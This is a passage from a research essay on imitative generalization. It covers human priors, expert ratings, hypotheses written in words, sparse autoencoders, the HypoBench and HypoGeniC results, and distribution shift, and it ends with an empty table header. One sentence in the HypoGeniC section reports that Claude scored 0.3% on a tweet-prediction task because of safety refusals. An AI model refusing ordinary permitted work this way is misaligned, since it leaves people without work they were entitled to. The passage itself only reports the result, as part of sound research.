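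An example from Lake and colleagues shows how a prior fitted to people's answers can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly miss this rule or find it less compelling. A prior fitted to their answers would therefore give the rule a low weight. Yet if asked whether a program might plausibly pick multiples of 6, many of the same people would probably say yes. They may not have noticed that both numbers are multiples of 6, and on reflection they would want to take the rule into account.

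A prior fitted to people's behaviour can therefore treat a hypothesis they overlooked as one they disbelieve. The search in imitative generalization is supposed to find hypotheses that people would accept but would not have thought of, and such a prior could penalise those hypotheses.

Direct ratings avoid that problem, but both they and a fitted prior can include mistakes and prejudices that people would reject on reflection. Someone's quick guesses about strangers might reveal a stereotype that the person would deny believing and would not want a machine to learn.

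None of these experiments measured an endorsed prior. To do that, researchers would have to show people what a prior implies, then let them argue about it and revise it. The accuracy results suggest that some revisions would be substantial. Many people would presumably prefer a different prior if they saw that the concepts could be learned more accurately with it than with their own.

### Expert ratings before and after testing

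Barnes's procedure would collect direct ratings, so it matters whether such ratings predict anything. Two studies of research ideas provide a partial test. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. Then 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. They rated the system's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10).

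The experts barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups put the same ideas near the top and the bottom. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility scores (0.10).

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending an average of 103 hours on it. Experts then reviewed the resulting papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average ratings out of 10 before and after the work, and how well an idea's first rating predicted its second.

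| Rating | 24 AI ideas, before and after | 19 human ideas, before and after | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78, 4.73 | 4.91, 4.90 | -0.02 | -0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65, 3.90 | 4.40, 4.48 | -0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00, 4.13 | 4.83, 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38, 3.41 | 4.60, 3.97 | -0.09 | 0.16 |

Of these ratings, effectiveness is the closest to the plausibility of a hypothesis, because it concerns whether the proposed method will beat existing ones. Before the work was done, experts rated the AI ideas 1.2 points higher on effectiveness than the human ideas, but this lead disappeared once they saw results. Among ideas from the same source, the early ratings hardly predicted the later ones. These correlations are imprecise because there were few ideas. For the human ideas, the measured correlation was 0.02, which is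 compatible with a true correlation between about -0.4 and 0.5.

One reason for the gap is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would then be. A plausibility rating should measure how likely the method is to work, so clearer instructions might produce better ratings. Reviewers also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs only after reading about actual experiments. The researchers who carried out the ideas dropped a planned human evaluation from six of the AI ideas, but excluding those six did not change the result.

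The studies are a hard test of human judgment, because experts had to compare reasonable ideas within one narrow field. People could be poor at this and still tell a sensible rule from an absurd one, as with the bare list of four numbers. But a strong search will produce many hypotheses that sound sensible, and these experts overrated the machine-written proposals in particular.

The first study also shows how an imitation of expert judgment can fail. Its system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and had a language model rank the rest. When shown pairs of conference submissions, the model picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. On the ideas in the study, the same ranking method agreed with the experts only 53.3% of the time. The experts often disagreed with one another, which limits how well any model could have matched their judgments.

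### How much data outweighs a prior

As with the husky photographs, a small advantage on every case can outweigh even a good prior. Suppose a shortcut fits each case in D better than the intended rule by 0.02 log units, making the right answer about 2% more probable each time. Over 1,000 cases, the shortcut gains 20 log units, enough to overcome a prior disadvantage of 10. Over a million cases, the intended rule would win only if the prior put the shortcut more than 20,000 log units behind, and no plausibility rating could reasonably justify a gap that large.

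When two rules fit D equally well, the prior only has to rank the more plausible one higher. z\* would be the same if labellers put the shortcut 3 below the other rule instead of 10 below.

Some of a shortcut's advantage may come from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the 1,000 cases are really 50 photographs, each with 20 near-identical copies. A formula that treats every copy as independent gives the shortcut its full advantage of 20, but 50 separate photographs would justify an advantage of only 1. A prior disadvantage of 10 should then have been enough to outweigh it.

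Forgetting has a similar effect in people. In the logical concepts study, Ellis gave older examples less weight, by a power law with a fitted exponent. If the exponent were 1, 1,000 examples would count for about as much as 7.5 fresh ones, and the shortcut's gain of 20 would shrink to 0.15. So a prior can matter a lot for predicting people who forget, even if it would hardly affect the conclusion of someone who remembers all of D.

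### Substitutes for a human prior

Most systems that search for hypotheses use something easier to collect than human judgments. One option is the probability a language model assigns to the hypothesis's text, as in Ellis's pretrained prior. This needs no new data, but the probability is higher for common phrasing as well as for sensible content.

Length is even simpler to measure. With a prior inversely proportional to word count, as in Zendo, doubling the length of a rule lowers its log prior by only 0.69. If the longer rule raises the log likelihood of each case by 0.02, it makes up the difference within 35 cases. The penalty also ignores a rule's content, so a short rule that describes a shortcut gets a higher prior than a longer rule that describes the right feature.

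A person can also filter the hypotheses, as in the ARC experiments where someone picked out a correct rule. That person had seen the examples, so the choice reflected both how well each rule fit them and how plausible it was.

Statisticians have begun asking language models for priors directly. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to suggest priors, then to check and reconsider them. The models could identify the correct direction of associations, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. In the objective of imitative generalization, such overconfidence would rule out some true hypotheses unless a lot of data favoured them.

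It is hard to tell whether such a prior comes from knowledge about the subject or from a habit of giving certain numbers. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) includes a control for this. A model reads the names and descriptions of the variables in a regression and, without seeing any data, gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for each effect. The control version replaces the names with labels such as "feature_1" and uses generic descriptions. Any advantage of the named version must then come from what the model knows about the variables.

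A model can also translate a person's stated belief into numbers, so the prior still comes from the person. *LLM-Prior* (2025) used a model to turn one belief about a coin, held by someone "quite confident", into a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which is centred on one half. After eight heads in ten tosses, the most probable value for the chance of heads rose from 0.5 to 0.667. But Beta(5, 5) puts about 95% of its probability between 0.21 and 0.79, and many people who call themselves quite confident would mean a much narrower range. The person would need to see what the distribution implies before accepting it.

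Language models also have unintended priors. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) inferred them from the probabilities that models give to possible answers, much as Ellis inferred a prior from people's judgments. In one test, small Gemma and Llama models were asked how far each letter in a coded message had been shifted along the alphabet. The messages were random letters, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Every model still gave some shifts higher probabilities than others, and the favored shifts differed from model to model. If a developer used a model instead of people to rate hypotheses, biases like these would affect the ratings, and switching to another model could change which hypothesis was chosen.

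## How much of a dataset can be put into words

Imitative generalization needs a readable text that predicts the dataset D about as well as a trained neural network would. If no such text exists, developers have to give up either accuracy or readability, however good the human prior is. Christiano proposed a measure of how much they give up: the share of a predictor's improvement over guessing that people could reproduce from the text alone.

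A text may capture only a small share of a dataset because language can't express the rest, because the search missed a better text, or because the reader misapplied a good one. Researchers can rule out the first cause by generating the data from known sentences, so that a perfect text certainly exists. On real data, nobody knows how good the best text would be.

### Models with sentences as parameters

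One sentence rarely covers everything that distinguishes two collections, so an obvious next step is to combine many sentences and give each a numerical weight. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, built statistical models of this kind. Each sentence is a short statement, such as "is sports-related", that a language model marks as true (1) or false (0) of a text. The probability of a text x is

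p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)),

where φ_k(x) is the mark for sentence k and w_k is its weight. Suppose "is in English" has a weight of -5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. A French article about sport scores 3 and an English article about art scores -5, so the model considers the French article e^8, or about 3,000, times as probable.

The same formula covers several kinds of analysis. For clustering, each cluster is described by one sentence and spreads its probability evenly over the texts that fit that sentence, so narrow sentences have the same advantage as narrow rules in the Number Game. For a time series, the weights change gradually from one date to the next. For classification, the true-or-false marks go into an ordinary logistic regression, which gives each class its own weights.

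The weights are easy to fit, but gradient descent can't be applied directly to sentences. This was one of Barnes's reasons for doubting that z could be plain text. Zhong and colleagues instead search over vectors and translate them into words.

1. They replace each sentence with a vector. In place of the true-or-false mark, they use the dot product of that vector with the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dot products change smoothly, so gradient descent can improve the vectors.
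2. To translate a vector, they sort a sample of texts by their dot products and show the sorted list to GPT-3.5, which writes candidate sentences about what the highest-scoring texts have in common.
3. A second model, Flan-T5, marks each candidate true or false of each text. The five candidates whose marks correlate best with the dot products stay in the running.
4. For ten rounds, they drop the least useful sentence, fit a new vector in its place, translate it and keep the candidate that gives the data the highest likelihood.

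The last step guards against the mismatch that Khashabi and colleagues found between trained vectors and the words nearest to them. The likelihood comes from the sentence's own marks, so a bad translation scores lower than a better one.

The tests used planted answers, such as the topic labels of news articles. The table shows how well the recovered sentences picked out the same texts as the planted ones. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.

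| Method | Clustering (average of five datasets) | Time series (average of four) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes sentences from samples | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Vectors translated once, with no later rounds | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Later rounds, but with candidates chosen at random | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Both the vectors and the repeated rounds helped on every dataset, but recovery got worse as the number of planted topics grew. F1 was 0.86 with 4 topics, 0.70 with 9, 0.68 with 14, 0.51 with 15 and 0.45 with 21. The datasets differ in other ways, but the pattern is discouraging for a scheme that might need thousands of statements. A perfect set of sentences existed in every case, so the limits of language can't explain the shortfall.

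Some descriptions score highly even though they differ in meaning from the planted topic. In a collection of encyclopedia entries, the method described the planted topic "athlete" as "sports" and scored an F1 of 0.98, because almost every entry about sport was about an athlete. An article about a stadium would fit "sports" but not "athlete".

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) treats all of a model's parameters as one readable text. One of the main advantages it claims is that prior knowledge is easy to add, since a developer can write it into the text. In imitative generalization, by contrast, people judge texts that a search has found.

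### Choosing the features before the words

The method of Zhong and colleagues is slow on large datasets because a language model has to check every candidate sentence against every text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a system that avoids most of this checking by selecting features numerically and putting only the selected ones into words.

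1. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each text's embedding from a few active features. For restaurant reviews, it had 1,024 features and used 32 of them per review. It does not see the labels at this stage.
2. A regression predicts the label from the features, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference. It does this three times, and the system keeps the description that best predicts the feature's activity on other texts.
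4. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, marks whether each description is true of each held-out text, and a regression on those marks shows how well the descriptions predict the label.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the third step can lose. Let Z be 1 when a feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when its description is true of the text. For a label Y between 0 and 1, the separation S(Z) is the gap between the average label when Z is 1 and when Z is 0, ignoring its sign. Then

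|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description is true, and recall is how often the description is true when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30, the feature is inactive in 90% of texts, and its description is false for 90% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.95, δ is about 0.06 and the description has a separation of at least 0.24. If they are both 0.79, δ is 0.23 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.07. The bound therefore guarantees a substantial separation only when the description is very accurate or the feature's own separation is large.

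The team predicted which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. Every method produced 20 hypotheses per task. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the regression on those hypotheses explains.

| Method | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Headlines (AUROC) | Reviews (R²) | Congress (AUROC) |
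|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Sentences as parameters (Zhong and colleagues) | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic, which groups texts by topic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC, in which a model proposes hypotheses and revises them after errors | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

On the Congress data, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the method of Zhong and colleagues took 15 hours and cost $70 on a smaller sample.

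HypoGeniC's higher score on reviews is less impressive because one of its most predictive hypotheses, that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restates the question. GPT-4o-mini's marks for this hypothesis therefore reflect its own judgment of the rating. Like the instruction to copy a network's output, such a hypothesis can raise the score on Christiano's measure without explaining what a disappointed review contains.

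The Congress results include a probable shortcut. Among the hypotheses pointing to a Republican speaker, use of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" had the largest separation. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so the phrase probably marks the party running the day's business. HypotheSAEs has no human prior that could rank such a hypothesis lower, but anyone who knows how Congress works can read the hypothesis and question it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the second step so that researchers can control for variables they name in advance, which could include whether a speech is procedural.

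### Where predictive power disappears

Movva and colleagues also measured performance at each stage, starting with a simple model trained directly on the embeddings. Performance dropped at different stages on the three tasks.

On headlines, the largest drop in AUROC, 0.08, came when the autoencoder's features replaced the embeddings, before the features were described in sentences. Larger autoencoders didn't help, perhaps because the dataset was too small to train them. On reviews, performance held up until sentences replaced the features, and then R² fell by 0.06. On Congress, the sentences predicted as well as the 20 features they described, and the only loss came from using 20 of the 4,096 features.

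Twenty true-or-false marks sort texts into at most about a million groups, and every text in a group gets the same prediction. Longer lists can predict better. When the researchers asked for 100 hypotheses about Congress, 33 were significant. A model using only the phrases that an earlier study had linked to each party had an AUROC of 0.61, and adding the 33 hypotheses raised it to 0.74. A person could use this list by answering 33 simple questions about a speech and letting a computer add up the weights, but would find it harder to judge whether all 33 weights were plausible together.

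The wording of each description matters too. For reviews, the team wrote ten descriptions of each of the 20 features. The most accurate descriptions gave an R² of 0.76 and the least accurate gave 0.61. One feature's best description, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in ratings on its own. Its worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained almost nothing. A developer who saw only the worst description might conclude that the feature had no good one.

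Other researchers have reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, particularly for steering or detecting known concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that these results aren't evidence against using autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody has named in advance. A search for z requires discovering such concepts.

### Planted rules with interacting features

A weighted list assumes that each statement contributes separately. Suppose a college admits applicants who have either a top grade in maths or a publication, but not both. If half the applicants have each qualification and the two are unrelated, knowing whether an applicant has one doesn't help predict admission, so a regression on single features would discard both. The list needs a statement that mentions the two together. With 20 features, there are 190 possible pairs and 4,845 sets of four.

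*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models find planted rules as these complications increase. The benchmark has 194 datasets across seven real tasks and five synthetic ones. In the main synthetic experiment, a decision tree determines whether students get into college, and the researchers vary the number of features, the depth of the tree, the share of wrong labels and the number of irrelevant features.

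The discovery rate combines a language model's judgments of whether a generated hypothesis mentions a planted feature and how correctly it describes that feature's relationship to the outcome. Using HypoGeniC with one feature and clean labels, the best of four models had a discovery rate of 93.8% and the worst had 75.0%.

The models had little trouble with rules that combined two features. Llama's discovery rate rose from 87.5% to 100%, and Qwen's from 81.3% to 93.8%. With trees three or four levels deep, scores fell sharply for every model, and the best reached only 38.8%. Adding more features also made the rules harder to recover. Noise and irrelevant features each hurt performance as much as depth did, cutting the discovery rate of the strongest model, a DeepSeek reasoning model, to about 40%.

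Averaged over all settings, HypoGeniC's hypotheses mentioned 93% to 98% of the planted features, depending on the model, but their descriptions of the relationships scored only 0.43 to 0.48 out of 1. The models usually noticed that a feature such as maths grades mattered, but often failed to describe how. The 93% to 98% figures are inflated, because a hypothesis about several features gets credit for matching any one of them.

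The proposers' bias toward unsurprising rules affected the results. Liu and colleagues reversed the rules so that, for example, students with an F in maths were admitted. Three of the four models still found simple reversed rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% for more complicated ones. A proposer that seldom suggests surprising rules acts as a prior that nobody chose. People might share some of this bias, but in imitative generalization they would at least see the reversed rule and decide how plausible it was.

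The models tested in HypoBench date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models might do much better. Newer benchmarks contain harder patterns. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants several causal mechanisms in each dataset, including effects that change direction when another variable changes and effects that differ between subgroups. It also includes Simpson's reversal, where a trend found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) has models explain scientific data whose underlying mechanism is fully specified. *Before the Action* (2026) covers open-ended problems with no single correct hypothesis, so it can't measure how much of a planted answer a model recovers.

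### Whether existing words are enough

All the planted rules were easy to state, but much of what people know is hard to put into words. A person can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not write a description that would let a stranger do the same. A network trained on millions of cases may contain much knowledge of this kind.

John Hewitt makes a stronger argument in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which summarises two 2025 papers written with Robert Geirhos, Been Kim and Oyvind Tafjord. Language models form their concepts from trillions of words and many kinds of training signal, so there is little reason for those concepts to match the ones that human words developed to describe. Hewitt concludes that people need new words to discuss the models' concepts.

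The researchers create such a word by freezing a language model and training only the embedding of one new token on a set of examples. They then ask the model what the word means. To check the model's explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and see whether it produces the same behaviour.

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on very terse, one-sentence answers. The small model Gemma-3-4B gave "lack" as a synonym for it, which looked like a mistake. When they then asked the model for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", it replied with little more than a list of ingredients. This was much closer in tone to the training examples than its reply when asked for a single sentence. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not involved in the training. Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms.

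This shows that a model's associations with a word can differ from a person's, but it is weaker evidence that English has no suitable word. A person reading the recipe might call it clipped or telegraphic, and the comparison with "single-sentence" doesn't rule out that one of those words would have worked as well. For imitative generalization, "lack" has the same defect as an evil twin, because a person reading it would not predict short answers.

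Longer explanations are easier to read but not always consistent. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote in one reply that the answers showed no understanding of the prompt. In another it described cut-off sentences, missing words and random characters. These two descriptions would lead a person to expect quite different answers.

The usual reply to arguments about vocabulary is that text is not limited to single familiar words. A sentence can draw on everything its reader already knows, and He and Chen note that natural language keeps shades of meaning that formal code loses. If a sentence is not enough, the text can add a list of details, and if that fails, it can give examples and a name for whatever they have in common. People learned the word "husky" in roughly this way, though few of them could define it.

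The experiments partly support this reply. The Congress results show that longer lists can convey more information. In HypoBench, statements conveyed more than examples alone. All four models predicted held-out cases better with HypoGeniC's hypotheses than with a few labelled examples, three of them by at least 1.8 percentage points and the fourth by 4.5. That comparison didn't include a text with both hypotheses and examples, which is what the reply recommends.

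Coined words also bring back the problem of the huskies on snow. A word defined by those photographs could mean the breed or the background, so the reader now has to work out how to generalize. This might be an improvement, since people would probably guess that the word refers to the dog. But people can't assign a prior to a statement containing the word until they have learned what it means, and Hewitt's test measures how the word affects a model, not whether people can learn to apply it.

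### Estimates of how much the text explains

HypoBench's real tasks allow the most direct estimate of Christiano's measure. They are two-way choices, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, or predicting which of two tweets people will share more. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the labelled data, got 84.7% right on held-out cases of the same kind. The best score from written hypotheses was 76.0%, by Qwen, using both the data and published research. If guessing scores 50%, the hypotheses account for 26.0 of the 34.7 points the Llama model gained over guessing, or 75%. Qwen's hypotheses from HypoGeniC, which uses only the data, scored 72.9% and account for 66%.

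These figures overstate how much the text contributes, because Qwen already scored 61.0% with no hypotheses. Measured from that score, the gains from the two sets of hypotheses were 63% and 50% of the trained model's gain.

These shares also depend heavily on the reader. With the same hypotheses that Qwen used to score 76.0%, a GPT model scored 64.1%, which lowers the share from 75% to 41%. With GPT's own hypotheses, GPT scored 71.9%, but Llama scored 62.4%, below the 66.0% it scored without any. The measure therefore describes a text together with a particular reader, and Christiano's version would use predictions of human readers.

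*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) tried something similar with models of tabular data, such as medical measurements. One language model described how two trained models differ. Another used the description and the first model's outputs to predict the second model's outputs. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the predictions were up to 80% accurate. Copying the first tree's answers would be right 75% to 80% of the time, so the description explained at most a fifth of the disagreement. When the language model writing the description could also read the trees' structure, accuracy rose to 90%, which means the description explained 50% to 60% of the disagreement. A decision tree can be written out completely in words, so the remaining errors came from the model that wrote the description or the one that used it.

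The table collects these estimates along with those that follow from the measurements by Movva and colleagues.

| Domain | Predictor to match | Result with readable text | Share of the improvement explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven two-way text tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Fine-tuned Llama, 84.7% correct | 76.0%, or 72.9% from the data alone | 75%, or 66% |
| Headline clicks (Movva and colleagues) | Simple model on embeddings, AUROC of at least 0.77 | 0.69 | About 71% at most |
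| Restaurant ratings (Movva and colleagues) | 20 numerical features, R² of about 0.82 | 0.76 | About 93% |
| Party of speakers in Congress (Movva and colleagues) | 20 numerical features, AUROC of about 0.70 | 0.70 | Nearly all, though all 4,096 features together predicted better |
| Differences between decision trees (Doda and colleagues) | The second tree's own outputs | Up to 80%, or 90% with the trees' structure | At most 20%, or 50% to 60% |

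The high figure for restaurant ratings is unsurprising, since people write reviews to explain their ratings. The predictors in the middle three rows are also fairly weak. A large network fine-tuned on the same 200,000 reviews might find patterns that a simple model on fixed embeddings misses, which would lower the share.

The measure can exceed 100% on puzzles with exact rules. On List Functions, a program applying GPT-4's written rules solved more tasks than GPT-4 did by answering directly.

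All of these estimates use models or programs as readers. There appear to be no published estimates for human readers, or for image classification, long-range forecasting or protein structure. In the image experiments, researchers compared phrases with one another or with known differences, but did not measure how much of a trained classifier's accuracy the phrases could reproduce. Barnes gave protein structure as an example of knowledge that might not fit into words, and it would be a useful test because networks predict it far better than unaided people do.

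## Whether hypotheses hold on new kinds of data

Most scores in these experiments come from new cases of the same kind as the old ones. The promise of imitative generalization is that when D′ differs from D, a hypothesis people find sensible will keep working more often than one they find odd.

### A test in which only plausibility differs

A decisive test needs pairs of hypotheses that predict D equally well but disagree about D′, such as the wolf-like dog and the white pixels. People who have seen neither dataset say which hypothesis in each pair is more plausible, and researchers then check which one better predicts the true answers in D′. If plausibility were no guide to accuracy on D′, people would pick the better predictor about half the time. With 100 pairs, picking it 60% of the time would be two standard errors above chance.

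The two hypotheses in a pair should be about equally long, and the same reader should apply both. The pairs should come from a real search, because people would easily reject shortcuts that researchers had invented to look silly. In some pairs the less plausible hypothesis should be the true one, since implausible hypotheses are sometimes true.

Comparing a written hypothesis with a neural network is a weaker test, because the hypothesis is shorter, it leaves fewer parameters to adjust, and a pretrained model usually applies it. Any of these differences could help the hypothesis generalize, regardless of what people think of it.

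### Shortcuts that people had to recognise

Zhong and colleagues used their 2022 system, which ranks sentences by how well they distinguish two collections of text, to look for shortcuts in well-known datasets. One was MNLI, in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. They gave the system only the second sentences, and its descriptions of the contradictions included "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". A model can therefore spot many contradictions from words like "not" and "never" without reading the first sentence. Other researchers had reported this flaw in 2018.

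The system reported that spam in a dataset of text messages "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To find out whether this affected classifiers, the researchers took a RoBERTa model that was 99% accurate on messages from the dataset and gave it ten messages about their own research, all containing links. The model classified all ten as spam, but classified them all as legitimate when the researchers removed the links.

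The SUBJ dataset, which contrasts quotes from film reviews with plot summaries, also allows a shortcut. A classifier could score well by recognising film reviews, but fail on opinions about anything else.

The system had no prior that could count against these descriptions. Zhong and colleagues leave users to judge them, for example by deciding whether sounding like a review is an acceptable substitute for being subjective.

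A human prior might not have rejected the spam description either, because people would find it quite plausible that spam contains more links. They would reject the stronger rule that the classifier seems to have learned, that any message with a link is spam. Someone who believed only the weaker claim could still recognise a message about research as legitimate, even if it contained a link. A hypothesis therefore has to name the feature and state how strongly it predicts the label.

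The same system can describe how new data differs from old. When the researchers compared MNLI with SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, the system generated the description "describes a picture" for SNLI. Someone who knew this could check whether a hypothesis about MNLI depended on the kind of text.

People also make the final judgment in more recent work on images. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and one of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring". It responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness. The method found the concept, and the researchers identified it as a shortcut.

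### HypoGeniC on familiar and shifted data

In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly tested written hypotheses on shifted data. Their system, HypoGeniC, keeps a bank of 3 or 20 hypotheses, which it improves as it works through labelled examples.

1. A language model reads ten examples and writes the initial hypotheses.
2. For each further example, the model makes a separate prediction with each of the highest-scoring hypotheses, and the system updates their scores.
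3. If enough of those predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool of errors.
4. When the pool reaches ten, the model writes new hypotheses to explain the errors. The system scores them and keeps the best of the old and new.

The score of a hypothesis is

accuracy + α √(log t / n),

where n is the number of examples that have tested it, t is the number of training steps so far, and α is 0.5. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with little testing. At step 100, a hypothesis that is 60% accurate on 25 examples scores 0.81, slightly ahead of one that is 70% accurate on 100 examples. The bonus stops the system from discarding a good hypothesis after a few unlucky cases. It ignores what the hypothesis states, so it does not act as a human prior.

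Zhou and colleagues used four tasks. In an invented one, customers always buy shoes that match their shirts. The other three were telling genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones, picking which of two headlines got more clicks, and picking which of two tweets got more retweets. People tell the genuine hotel reviews from the fake ones at about chance level. The table gives the percentage of 300 test cases that each method got right. In the last three rows, the first figure is for a model that saw three examples, and the second is for the same model with HypoGeniC.

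| Method | Shoe colours | Fake reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on 200 cases (on 1,000) | 100 (100) | 84.0 (91.0) | 49.0 (60.0) | 50.7 (62.0) |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on 200 cases (on 1,000) | 100 (100) | 88.7 (92.3) | 49.7 (60.0) | 50.3 (51.3) |
| Claude 2.1 | 75.0, 100 | 51.0, 75.3 | 60.0, 61.3 | 0.3, 62.0 |
| Mixtral | 79.0, 98.0 | 56.3, 68.0 | 55.3, 60.3 | 48.7, 62.7 |
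| GPT-3.5 | 49.0, 100 | 55.0, 60.7 | 60.0, 63.7 | 62.0, 61.0 |

HypoGeniC clearly helped Claude and Mixtral on fake reviews, though the trained networks still scored much higher. Its other gains on real data are less certain, because each HypoGeniC score is the best of many settings and most scores have a margin of error of five or six points. For example, 63.7% on headlines is not clearly better than 60.0%. Claude scored 0.3% on tweets because of safety refusals, which inflates the average gain on that task.

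The shifted test used hotel reviews from four cities and from different websites. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.0% for RoBERTa and from 88.7% to 78.7% for Llama, both trained on 200 Chicago reviews. Claude's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.7% with its single best hypothesis, and from 68.0% to 74.7% when it took a weighted vote among the relevant ones.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the hypotheses' 74.7% accuracy is higher than RoBERTa's, but the lead is only 1.7 points. Llama was more accurate than both, at 78.7%, or 88.7% after training on 1,000 cases. So the hypotheses lost less accuracy than the networks did, but they were never the most accurate way to classify the new reviews.

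One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses was that genuine reviews are more likely to mention special occasions such as birthdays and weddings. This could apply to hotels anywhere, while a network may learn word patterns that are useful only for Chicago hotels. The experiment doesn't show whether this difference is why the hypotheses held up.

Accuracy also depended on how the model used the hypotheses. In one version, the model saw each hypothesis alongside training reviews that it had classified correctly, then chose a hypothesis and answered in the same step. Accuracy on the shifted reviews fell for all three models, from 63.0% to 54.7% for Mixtral. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of the training reviews. Filling gaps in a text with examples has this drawback because the examples can carry over the quirks of D.

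Much of the accuracy depended on which model applied the hypotheses. On the Chicago reviews, GPT-3.5's hypotheses scored 57.3% when GPT-3.5 applied them and 75.3% when Claude did. Claude scored only 31.0% with no hypotheses or examples, so it needed the hypotheses, but it also used some knowledge or skill that GPT-3.5 lacked.

All of these hypotheses were chosen without regard to plausibility. Zhou and colleagues warn that little would stop the method from confirming a stereotype that the data seemed to support.

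### Adding hypotheses from published research

Published research is one record of what informed people already believe. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise relevant papers and write hypotheses from the summaries, then combined these with hypotheses from HypoGeniC. HypoGeniC scores hypotheses only on how well they fit the data at hand, so it tended to rate those from the literature too low. One version therefore reserved half of the 20 places in the hypothesis bank for randomly chosen hypotheses from the literature. This works as a crude prior, since those hypotheses stay in the bank however badly they fit the data.

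The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five shifted datasets. Three covered fake hotel reviews, persuasive writing and signs of stress in Reddit posts. The other two covered stories written by AI, with one AI model's stories as D and another's as D′, then the reverse. With both models, hypotheses from the literature alone did worse than three labelled examples on all five datasets. Reserving places for these hypotheses in HypoGeniC's bank raised accuracy in seven of ten comparisons, and the average gain over all ten was 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 points because they take the best of three combined methods in each comparison.

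Another version had the model repeatedly revise HypoGeniC's hypotheses based on the literature. This lowered accuracy on AI-written stories by an average of 13.6 points, probably because research on that subject offered few cues a reader could use. It helped on most of the other tasks. A prior built from existing knowledge can reduce accuracy when that knowledge is limited.

On familiar data, HypoGeniC alone was sometimes the most accurate method, particularly with Llama. A useful prior would produce this pattern, because it would fit D slightly less well but predict D′ better. But the literature also supplied new hypotheses, so the gain may have come from having more to choose from rather than from preferring plausible ones.

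Liu and colleagues collected plausibility ratings from 30 people with graduate degrees in social science. The table shows the average ratings for hypotheses about fake reviews alongside accuracy on the shifted reviews. HypoRefine is the version that revises hypotheses using the literature. NotebookLM and HyperWrite are commercial tools that used only the papers.

| Source of the hypotheses | Plausibility, out of 5 | Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy with Llama |
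|---|---|---|---|
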